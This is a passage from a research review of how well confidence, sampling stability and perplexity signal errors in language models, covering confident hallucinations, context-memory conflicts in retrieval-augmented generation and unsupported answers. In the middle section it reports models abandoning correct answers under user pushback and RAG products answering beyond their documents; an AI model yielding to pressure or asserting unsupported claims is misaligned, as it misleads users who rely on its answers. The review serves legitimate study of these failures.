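The hydrochloric acid answer is wrong (the gas is hydrogen chloride), but neither its confidence nor its stability gives any warning.

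In the second case, the probability is likely low because the same answer can start in different ways. The benchmark's reference answer is "biodiversity", so Simhi and colleagues count "species richness" as an error, although it is the standard ecological term for the number of species in an area. The boxer example has almost the same confidence score but a much higher semantic entropy. Repeated sampling can therefore help distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer.

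The sentence with the year looks reliable only because its confidence score averages over nineteen tokens that are easy to predict. About four out of five new samples would give a different year.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Simhi and colleagues looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. They call these CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, along with the base version of Gemma-2-27B. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of search-engine queries.

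They first tested what each model knew. For each question, they put three solved examples in the prompt, then generated one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. A model counted as knowing the answer if its responses consistently matched the reference answer exactly.

Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again after one of two introductions. In the "Child" version, the user describes a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. In the "Alice-Bob" version, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students are taking a hard test, Bob only needs to pass, and guessing can earn partial credit. To avoid counting correct answers as errors, the researchers discarded apparent errors that were synonyms or close spellings of the reference answer, along with some other doubtful cases. This removed 10% to 45% of them.

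They measured certainty in three ways: the first token's probability, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples at a temperature of 1. They counted the first token after any opening such as "The answer is".

For each measure, Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised the total of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Suppose four right answers score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four wrong ones score 0.85, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.55 misplaces only the wrong answer at 0.85, and no threshold does better. One of the four errors, or 25%, then counts as high-certainty. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for this step. In the natural mix, right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, which lowers the threshold and makes more errors count as high-certainty.

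Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty scores above the threshold. With the Child introduction, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Gemma-2-27B's certainty scores on its errors were about the same as Gemma-2-9B's, or slightly higher.

Some errors above the threshold are expected, because any detector with an AUROC below 1.0 will miss some. "High certainty" is also relative to each model's threshold, which is why the collection includes the "species richness" answer at 0.31. More importantly, the models made confident errors on questions they could answer, so missing knowledge cannot explain these errors.

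The same group's follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more ordinary prompts. Its knowledge test required all six answers to a question to be correct. The three base models passed on about 66% of TriviaQA questions and 31% to 35% of Natural Questions. At this temperature, the six answers were nearly always all correct or all wrong, with fewer than 6% of questions producing a mixture.

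The new prompts included 56 "realistic" prompts, which human annotators rated as more neutral than jailbreak prompts, and simple instructions to be truthful. Across all prompt types, the models got 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

To check the knowledge test, the group added a vector to each model's internal activations to shift them towards those typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions the model had failed all six times. The difference supports the claim that the models had the relevant knowledge.

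With the realistic prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were high-certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The table gives the percentages for Mistral-7B.

| Certainty measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1 | 42.1 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
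| Semantic entropy | 11.2 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 |

For the base model, semantic entropy classified fewer errors as high-certainty than the token-based measures did, but that advantage disappeared in the instruction-tuned version. These percentages are shares of errors, so high-certainty errors make up a smaller share of all the questions a model knew. Measured by first-token probability, the base model made high-certainty errors on roughly 1% of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and 4% in Natural Questions.

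### Whether the confident errors are noise

If high-certainty errors happened only because of a particular prompt, a different prompt would produce them on different questions. The first paper tests this with Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose each of two prompts produces 100 high-certainty errors, and 44 of them are on the same questions. The two sets cover 156 questions, so the similarity is 44/156, or about 28%.

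For comparison, Simhi and colleagues drew random sets of the same size from each prompt's errors, 10,000 times. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, Mistral-7B's high-certainty errors on TriviaQA had a similarity of 28%, compared with 5% for the random sets. The smallest difference was for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with semantic entropy, where the high-certainty errors had a similarity of 7% and the random sets 3%. All the differences were statistically significant. The follow-up found the same pattern across its realistic prompts. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the similarity was 41% for high-certainty errors and 14% for random sets.

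Chance selection therefore cannot explain these errors. The test is weaker evidence that they are a distinct kind of error, because the least certain errors also recurred. For base Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the similarity was 23% for the least certain errors and 28% for the most certain. The gap was wider in the instruction-tuned version, with 14% for the least certain and 36% for the most certain. A model's certainty on a question seems partly repeatable, whether high or low.

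### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues classify errors by stability instead of certainty. They call an error self-consistent if the wrong greedy answer has the same meaning as all fifteen answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. If any sample differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent. They do not try to establish whether the model knows the right answer.

On TriviaQA and SciQ (a set of science questions), inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but a greater share of those mistakes were stable across repeated answers. The comparison covered Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion.

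Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each detector had to separate correct answers from self-consistent errors in one test and from inconsistent errors in another. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the four models and two datasets, with the mean in brackets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
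|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 (0.56) | 0.65–0.86 (0.75) |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 (0.66) | 0.67–0.85 (0.79) |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.36–0.54 (0.46) | 0.82–0.92 (0.88) |
| Probe on the model's internal vectors | 0.75–0.86 (0.81) | 0.86–0.96 (0.91) |

The second detector uses the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked to judge its own answer. The probe figures come from training and testing on the same dataset. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on the other dataset, its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

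Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have an entropy close to zero, the minimum, so correct answers can't score much lower. If the errors and 90% of the correct answers score zero, and the other 10% of correct answers score higher, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because ties count as half and every other pair is in the wrong order.

The token-probability result is more informative because Tan and colleagues did not use token probability to select the errors. The mean AUROC for token probability fell from 0.75 to 0.56, so wrong answers that stayed the same usually had token probabilities similar to those of right answers. For these errors, confidence and stability go together, and both are misleading. Probes kept more of their accuracy, and adding a probe on a second model's internal vectors helped further.

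### Answers that change after a follow-up question

A model can give the same answer in every sample but change it when a user objects. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback changed roughly 40% to 45% of initially correct answers to wrong ones in a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. "Are you sure?" was among the most effective forms of pushback for Qwen, while emotional appeals were the most effective for Llama.

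In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked six models 700 multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers over eight rounds. The eight types of challenge included polite doubt, insults, claims of expertise and suggestions of a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, at 85%, but averaged 63% over the follow-up rounds when the challenges varied. GPT-4o was less accurate at first, at 78%, but more stable, averaging 71%.

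Li and colleagues also tracked GPT-4o's token confidence. Their figures show a looser relationship with accuracy than the close synchronisation they describe. Accuracy fell from 0.747 in the first round to 0.711 in the seventh, while confidence rose from 0.985 to 0.995. Apart from one value of 0.799 that looks like a misprint, confidence stayed between 0.968 and 0.995.

The scoring method partly explains this narrow range. The score is the geometric mean of five token probabilities, four from the fixed opening "The correct answer:" and one from the answer itself. If the four opening tokens have probabilities near 1, an answer with a probability of 0.5 still scores 0.87, and a score of 0.968 would correspond to an answer probability of about 0.85.

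Even so, GPT-4o's average accuracy over the eight rounds rose from 0.713 to 0.748 when Li and colleagues included the confidence scores in the conversation history.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether initial confidence predicts which answers will stay the same. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B began with higher confidence in the answers that did not change under persuasion than in those that did. Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse, with initial confidence of 2.85 for the answers that did not change and 3.59 to 4.01 for those that did. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested models judging other text. Their confidence was always between 70 and 100, yet appeals to authority reversed 74% of their verdicts.

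The wording of the first answer may give some warning that it will change. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that longer answers and those with more hedging were more likely to change under a counterargument. Hedging did not help separate right answers from wrong ones in the audit of Apple's model, so a feature can be related to stability without being a useful sign of correctness.

Some of these changes do not reflect uncertainty about the facts. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the user's attitude from any answer the user supplied. Asking again or agreeing with the model corrected almost no errors, whereas stating the right answer corrected many. Stating a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers wrong. Telling the model only that it was wrong made its answers less stable but no more accurate.

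Tran then tested 81 TriviaQA errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Further requests in the same chat corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

Token confidence often rose in later turns of these conversations, which Tran attributes to the model repeating its own text fluently. Answers repeated within one conversation are poor substitutes for independent samples because each answer makes the model more likely to repeat it.

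### Stability as a sign of a difficult question

Bao and colleagues compared how well several confidence signals indicate a problem's difficulty, which they defined as the share of other language models that got the problem wrong. The table gives the average rank correlation between each signal and difficulty on two sets of competition mathematics problems, E2H-AMC and HARP. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the problems fall in the same order on both measures. The last column covers only problems that the tested model answered correctly.

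| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Correctly answered problems, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 |

Both measures of stability were more closely related to difficulty than token entropy was, even among correct answers, so they can identify a question as risky when the model happened to get it right. This doesn't show that they are better at detecting wrong answers, which Bao and colleagues did not set out to measure. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages token entropy, because the score is an average over every token of the written working, and most of those tokens are not part of the final answer. The first two rows cover fewer models than the last two.

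Comparing only the answers to reworded questions can miss an inconsistency with the original answer. In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked to evaluate (x + 2)² when √(x + 2) = 2. It chose the wrong option for the original question but the right one for all seven rewordings. The inconsistency score was zero because those seven answers agreed with one another, even though they all differed from the answer the user would have seen. A developer checking a particular answer should include that answer in the comparison.

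### What repeated answers add, and what they cost

The strongest evidence for repeated sampling comes from the inconsistent errors in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where semantic entropy beat average token probability by 0.05 to 0.26 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. However, this test favours semantic entropy because it includes only errors whose meaning varied between samples.

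A realistic set of answers contains both kinds of error. If a share $s$ of the errors is self-consistent, a detector's overall AUROC is approximately a weighted average of its two results:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx s\cdot\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{self-consistent}}+(1-s)\cdot\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

Based on the mean values from their experiments, semantic entropy scores about 0.78 and token probability 0.71 when a quarter of the errors are self-consistent. When half are, they score 0.67 and 0.66. Token probability scores higher once the share of self-consistent errors passes about 56%. Since that share grows with model size, repeated sampling may help less as models improve.

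The choice of token score also matters. Gabriel and Wang found first-token confidence roughly equal to agreement among ten samples on short factual questions. In the first paper by Simhi and colleagues, refusing to answer when samples varied left more high-certainty errors than refusing when the first token had a low probability.

Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. Besides the ten extra runs, comparing every pair of samples for meaning can take 45 checks. The rewording test used by Bao and colleagues needs at least seven rewrites of the question, seven checks that its meaning hasn't changed, and seven new answers. Solution length, which needs no extra runs, was about as good an indicator of difficulty.

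For short answers, extra samples from the same prompt are most useful when token confidence is low, because they can show whether the answers differ in wording or in facts. When confidence is high, extra samples will mostly repeat the first answer, so changing the prompt is more informative. In the overlap test on TriviaQA, for more than half of the questions Mistral-7B answered incorrectly with high certainty under one introduction, its answer under the other was either correct or no longer high-certainty.

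## Does a model become less confident when it contradicts its source?

In the most direct test, which used two older open models, confidence usually stayed about the same or rose when the model's answer contradicted a retrieved passage. By contrast, when the prompt contains no source, a wrong answer often has a low token probability because the model never learned the fact well. A retrieved passage gives the model a second source of information, which may disagree with what it learned in training.

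### Why a model answers against its source

Liu and Roth (2025) give an example of a context-memory conflict in *Conflicts in Texts*. A user asks who the chief executive of Amazon Web Services is. A passage in the prompt states that Matt Garman has held the post since June 2024, but the model learned in training that Andy Jassy holds it.

In a standard language model, the passage and the model's memory both affect the logits of the next token, with no separate step for choosing between them. Suppose that without the passage, the model gives "Jassy" a probability of 0.90, "Garman" 0.02 and all other names 0.08. If the passage's only effect were to add 3 to the logit of "Garman", the three probabilities would become 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06. "Jassy", which contradicts the source, would still be the most likely answer, but its probability would be lower.

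A detector based on token confidence works only if something like this happens. But a real passage changes many logits at once. For example, it may make the model more likely to reply with a bare name instead of a full sentence, which would also raise the probability of "Jassy".

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on six kinds of fact, using very simple conflicts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models were more likely to give the memorised answer, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. This was partly because small models had often never learned the fact.

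Later training had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers, lowering it by 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 models and raising it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. The phrasing of the question could have a larger effect, changing the share in Qwen3-14B by up to 95 points even when the false statement in the prompt stayed the same.

### What decides which answer wins

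A model is less likely to follow a passage that makes an implausible claim. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) took documents that answered 1,294 factual questions and changed the answers by varying amounts. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it followed documents that gave 30 or 45 mg.

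When only the model's original answer was right, GPT-4o followed the false document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time and kept their wrong answer about 4% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also compared the token probability of each original answer with how often the model followed the document. They did this for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, the three models whose probabilities they could read. The more probable the original answer, the less often the model followed the document. The slopes of the fitted lines ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a model would be 18 percentage points less likely to follow the document if its original answer had a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.5.

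This relationship makes contradictions harder to detect. The answers a model keeps despite a contradicting document tend to have had a high probability before the model saw the document, so they may still look safe even if the document lowers that probability somewhat.

Adding more documents to the prompt can weaken the influence of a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents, GPT-4o adopted 38% of the false answers, down from 58%. But the added documents also made correct ones less effective. Claude Opus followed a correct document 90% of the time when it appeared alone and 78% when it appeared with four others.

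The task matters too. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified facts that a model gave consistently across several prompts. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

Contradictions made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. When GPT-5.2 had to answer questions using only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than if the two agreed. When it had to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89% with agreeing passages, 72% with implausible contradictions and 34% with plausible ones. In both question-answering tasks, GPT-5.2 therefore drew on the source it was supposed to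 ignore.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer models with false statements such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The table shows the percentage of responses that adopted the false answer. The first two columns cover about 450 questions from PopQA, and the last covers 100.

| Model | Statement and question only | After the model had already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
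|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 51 |

When the prompt contained only the statement and the question, the first four models rarely departed from the statement. They did so more often when their own answer was already in the conversation, except for Gemini, which hardly changed. In that test, GPT-5.5 adopted 95% of the false answers about obscure subjects but 71% of those about well-known ones. DeepSeek V3 gave neither the statement's answer nor the one from its memory about a quarter of the time, so departing from the statement did not always mean returning to memory.

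### Why studies report opposite tendencies

Some researchers conclude that models answer from memory even when the prompt contradicts it, and others that models accept almost anything in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata compares two well-known experiments. Models ignored the passage they were given about 47% of the time in the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, and followed it about 96% of the time in the one by Xie and colleagues.

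Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the researchers made the passages. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing text, so the remaining details still fitted the original answer. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

Experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues partly support this explanation. When they replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. However, placing unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of false answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, and lowered the share in some newer models by up to 39 points. A change in how often a model follows its source therefore doesn't always reflect how convincing the source is.

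Tests with artificial passages can also exaggerate how often a document conflicts with the model's memory, so their rates are poor estimates of how many contradictions a user would see. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) compares such passages with claims and documents from real searches. The real documents rarely conflicted with the model's memory, and models resisted them less often.

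Commercial products also give answers that their documents don't support. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three RAG products loaded with the same 1,000 documents. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the test questions, which the researchers put to each product three times. Google's product answered in 98% of these trials, OpenAI's in 22% and CustomGPT.ai's in 17%.

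The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a small sample. The answers went beyond the documents but didn't necessarily contradict them. Of the 53 such answers from Google's product, 33 were correct, so a test of correctness would have counted them as successes even though the documents didn't support them.

### Five conditions for a useful uncertainty score

None of these experiments shows whether confidence falls when a model keeps an answer that its source contradicts. Soudani and colleagues tested this by asking each question twice, first alone and then with a passage. They set out five conditions that an uncertainty score should meet. In the table, the user asks the name of Manchester United's stadium.

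| Answer without the passage | Answer with the passage | What the passage says | What uncertainty should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | The stadium is Old Trafford | Fall |
| Wembley Stadium | Wembley Stadium | The stadium is Old Trafford | Rise |
| Wembley Stadium | Old Trafford | The stadium is Old Trafford | Fall |
| Old Trafford | Wembley Stadium | The stadium is Old Trafford | Rise |
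| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Nothing about the stadium | Stay about the same |

The second row matters most for detecting contradictions. There, the model keeps its wrong answer after reading a passage that contradicts that answer, so it should become less confident.

The conditions assume that the source is true and that it doesn't contradict itself. The second assumption is not always realistic. Liu and Roth cite a study in which Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. The conditions also leave out some cases, such as when a model switches from one answer that contradicts the source to another.

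Soudani and colleagues tested two open models, Llama2-chat with 7 billion parameters and Mistral-7B, on about 3,000 questions from each of the datasets PopQA, TriviaQA and NQ-open. They retrieved passages with BM25, a dense retriever, or BM25 followed by a reranker. For comparison, they also used a random irrelevant passage and a "right" passage chosen in advance, which for PopQA was the summary of the relevant Wikipedia page.

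They measured uncertainty in seven ways. The closest to token confidence is predictive entropy, the average negative log probability of $B$ sampled answers:

$$\mathrm{PE}(x)=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln P(r_b\mid x)$$

Predictive entropy was averaged over ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1, so it is not a single-run signal, although each term in the average comes from the probability of one answer. Lower values mean higher confidence. If all ten answers had a probability of 0.5, the predictive entropy would be 0.69.

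### What happened to uncertainty when the model read a passage

The table gives the average predictive entropy over all questions, whether or not the answer changed.

| Model | Questions | No passage | Irrelevant passage | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | PopQA | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama2-chat | NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| Llama2-chat | TriviaQA | 1.14 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
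| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

On PopQA, adding any passage, even an irrelevant one, lowered the measured uncertainty. With an irrelevant passage, Llama2-chat's uncertainty fell from 1.29 to 1.11, which means the geometric mean of its answer probabilities rose from about 0.28 to 0.33. With the right passage, that mean was about 0.71. On NQ-open, Mistral-7B was slightly more confident after an irrelevant passage than after the right one.

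Soudani and colleagues conclude that any added context lowers uncertainty, but on TriviaQA, an irrelevant passage raised predictive entropy in both models.

The prompts with a passage also limited the answer to ten tokens, while the prompt without one only asked the model to answer the question. Shorter answers tend to have higher sequence probabilities, so the different instructions may explain some of the fall after an irrelevant passage. They cannot explain the difference between the irrelevant and right passages, because those two prompts had the same instructions.

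Other experiments also suggest that the effect of irrelevant text depends on the setting. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten irrelevant documents to ten retrieved ones reduced both accuracy and certainty for most RAG methods on two of three tasks. Those models also had retrieved documents in the prompt, whereas the five-condition test gave the model only the irrelevant passage.

### Whether uncertainty met the five conditions

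The next table shows the results for Llama2-chat on PopQA. The first four rows use BM25 passages and the last uses random ones. "Right" and "wrong" describe the model's answers before and after it read the passage. Each row covers a different group of questions. Semantic entropy is higher here than in earlier examples because it is calculated from the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of their counts.

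| Answers | Expected change | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unchanged | Fall | 0.74 → 0.42 | 3.78 → 3.21 |
| Wrong, unchanged | Rise | 1.07 → 0.75 | 4.16 → 3.55 |
| Wrong, then right | Fall | 1.38 → 0.35 | 4.89 → 3.02 |
| Right, then wrong | Rise | 0.93 → 0.64 | 4.15 → 3.55 |
| Unchanged, irrelevant passage | No change | 0.90 → 0.91 | 3.90 → 4.32 |

Both scores fell in each of the first four rows, including the two where they should have risen. With irrelevant passages, average predictive entropy fell over all PopQA questions but rose slightly where the answer stayed the same (last row), so the overall fall must have come from questions on which the answer changed. Some of those changes may have been only in wording, because the researchers counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly.

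For unchanged wrong answers, the results were similar across the three datasets. Passages were retrieved by BM25, retrieved by the dense retriever or chosen in advance, giving nine combinations of dataset and passage type. Llama2-chat's predictive entropy fell in eight of the nine, but none of the falls was statistically significant and many were small. Its semantic entropy fell in all nine, significantly in seven. Mistral-7B's predictive entropy fell in eight, significantly in four. Neither type of entropy rose significantly in any combination for either model.

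The results give little sign of a useful pattern in individual answers that averages might hide. With passages from the dense retriever, predictive entropy rose for 42% to 48% of Llama2-chat's unchanged wrong answers and 22% to 43% of Mistral-7B's, depending on the dataset.

The fourth condition, in which a passage turns a right answer into a wrong one, had more mixed results. Predictive entropy should rise in this case, and on TriviaQA Llama2-chat's rose significantly with all three passage types, for example from 0.95 to 1.33 with BM25 passages. The scores were therefore of some use as a warning, but only on one of the three datasets.

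Wu and colleagues used token probabilities to choose between a model's answers with and without a document. Choosing the answer with the higher mean token probability raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. But the probabilities had very different distributions in the two settings, so a probability of 0.9 can be high for an answer without a document but ordinary for an answer with one. Comparing each answer's percentile within its own setting instead raised accuracy to 75.4%.

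### Whether the unchanged wrong answers contradicted the passage

The main version of the five-condition test counts an unchanged answer as a contradiction whenever it differs from the benchmark's reference answer, without comparing the answer with the passage.

This is reasonable if the passage states the right answer. But a passage retrieved by BM25 may not address the question, in which case there is no reason to expect confidence to fall. It may even support the wrong answer, which should raise confidence. Exact matching also marks a right answer as wrong if its wording differs from the reference.

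There are sometimes very few relevant cases. Percentages in Soudani and colleagues' appendix imply that Llama2-chat gave only 69 unchanged wrong answers on PopQA with BM25 passages, and only seven with the right passage. PopQA is therefore weak evidence for the second condition, although NQ-open and TriviaQA each had more than 100 such answers for each passage type.

The second version avoids some of these problems by using an entailment classifier to compare the answer with the passage. An unchanged answer counts as contradicted only if the classifier finds a contradiction.

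For Llama2-chat, this version gave weaker evidence that uncertainty falls. When the answer stayed the same and the passage contradicted it, predictive entropy fell in seven of nine combinations, but only one fall was significant. Semantic entropy fell in eight, three of them significantly. Again, neither score rose significantly in any combination. When the answer changed from one that the passage did not contradict to one that it did, semantic entropy fell significantly in all nine. The safest conclusion is that uncertainty did not reliably rise with contradiction, though the evidence that it fell for unchanged answers is mixed.

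A detector usually has access only to the uncertainty after the model has read the passage, so the score's level matters as well as its change. The next table gives Llama2-chat's predictive entropy for unchanged answers with passages from the dense retriever, grouped first by correctness and then by the classifier's verdict.

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Not contradicted by the passage | Contradicted by the passage |
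|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open | 1.22 | 2.15 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 1.44 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PopQA | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Wrong answers had higher predictive entropy, a measure of uncertainty, than right ones on all three datasets, but answers that the passage contradicted had slightly lower entropy than the others. With all three passage types included, average entropy was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations, but higher for contradicted answers in only three. Predictive entropy was therefore related to whether an answer was correct, but had little consistent relation to whether the passage contradicted it.

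This is consistent with the AUROCs for correctness, which were 0.62 to 0.68 for Llama2-chat and 0.64 to 0.79 for Mistral-7B with the same retriever. These scores are well above guessing, so a confidence score that fails the second condition can still help find wrong answers.

Classifier errors may explain part of the contrast in the table. On TriviaQA, the answers that the classifier marked as contradicted had a predictive entropy of about 0.79 before the model read the passage, close to the 0.72 for unchanged right answers and far below the 1.53 for unchanged wrong ones. Many of these answers may therefore have been correct, either because the passage was wrong or because the classifier misjudged them. This version also counts "neutral" answers as supported, so it cannot separate supported answers from those that go beyond the source.

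Soudani and colleagues derive a correction from the five conditions. The correction improves the AUROC, but it requires a second run and a separate check of the answer against the passage.

### Evidence from newer models

Llama2-chat, from 2023, and Mistral-7B are early models by current standards. Later models may use passages differently, but the evidence on their confidence covers only parts of the five-condition test.

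*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) covers a case close to the first condition. It compares the mean token log-probability of Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-80B with and without relevant passages, on questions that the model answered correctly both times. Confidence rose significantly in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but in none of the three that used Natural Questions, so passages that should have reinforced a correct answer did not always raise token confidence.

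That experiment included no wrong answers, so it cannot show what happens when a newer model contradicts its source. A September 2026 survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, still cites the results of Soudani and colleagues on that point. Sun and colleagues, and separately Jeripity Venkata, tested newer models that sometimes contradicted their sources, but neither experiment measured the token probabilities of those answers.

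### Confident answers from a false passage

A false passage can instead lead a model to agree with its source and be confidently wrong. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered a question about the president of the United States. With no passage, it answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when the model was trained. When given a sentence claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump", and the logits for its answer were higher.

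To test this more widely, they used questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from more than one passage. They had GPT-4.1-mini write misleading passages for questions that Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b could answer correctly on their own. The three models then answered each question fifteen times with no passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one. A question counted as mostly right if more than 60% of the answers were correct, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

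Zhou and colleagues compared uncertainty on questions where the model's answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong when it read a misleading passage. The uncertainty scores became generally lower and less spread out, whereas they might have risen if the model had detected a conflict with its memory. The shift was largest for Gemma3-12B and modest for Fanar1-9b. Zhou and colleagues present these distributions only as graphs, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other experiments.

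The uncertainty score also differs from token confidence. It uses the $K$ largest logits $a_k$ at each position:

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with logits of 10 and 8. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the uncertainty score is 2/(11 + 9) = 0.10. If both logits rise by 10, the probabilities stay the same but the score falls to 0.05. A lower score therefore does not prove that token probabilities rose. Zhou and colleagues also averaged only the lowest token scores in each response, so their graphs show the most confident parts of the answers and could fail to reveal a single uncertain name or date.

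The instructions also made agreement with the false passage more likely. With a passage in the prompt, the models had to answer only with facts from the sources and cite them. Repeating the false claim therefore followed the developer's instructions, and high confidence could reflect how clearly the passage stated the answer. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all five models adopted the false answer every time when told to use only the document, but three of them did so at most 12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

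These errors would also pass other common checks. The answers agree with the source, so they would pass a test of whether the source supports them. They are also often stable, since the share of correct answers with misleading passages was close to zero for many questions, and asking again would usually produce another wrong answer. To catch them, a developer would need evidence from outside the passage, such as a second source or the model's answer without the passage.

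## When does perplexity separate supported from unsupported answers?

Perplexity separates supported from unsupported answers well when researchers insert a false detail into an answer that otherwise follows its source. It works less well on errors models make on their own. When the source lacks the fact the question asks for, unsupported answers can even have lower perplexity than supported ones. Ansari and Agrahari (2026) report all three results in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*

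### Altering one detail

They tested four instruction-tuned open models, Phi-3-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD. To get supported answers, they had each model answer from retrieved passages in the usual way. To get unsupported ones, they told the model to make one unsupported change and keep the answer short. The model could change a name, date or number, combine facts from separate passages into a claim found in none of them, or add a plausible detail missing from the passages. They kept an altered answer only if a language model acting as judge labelled it unsupported.

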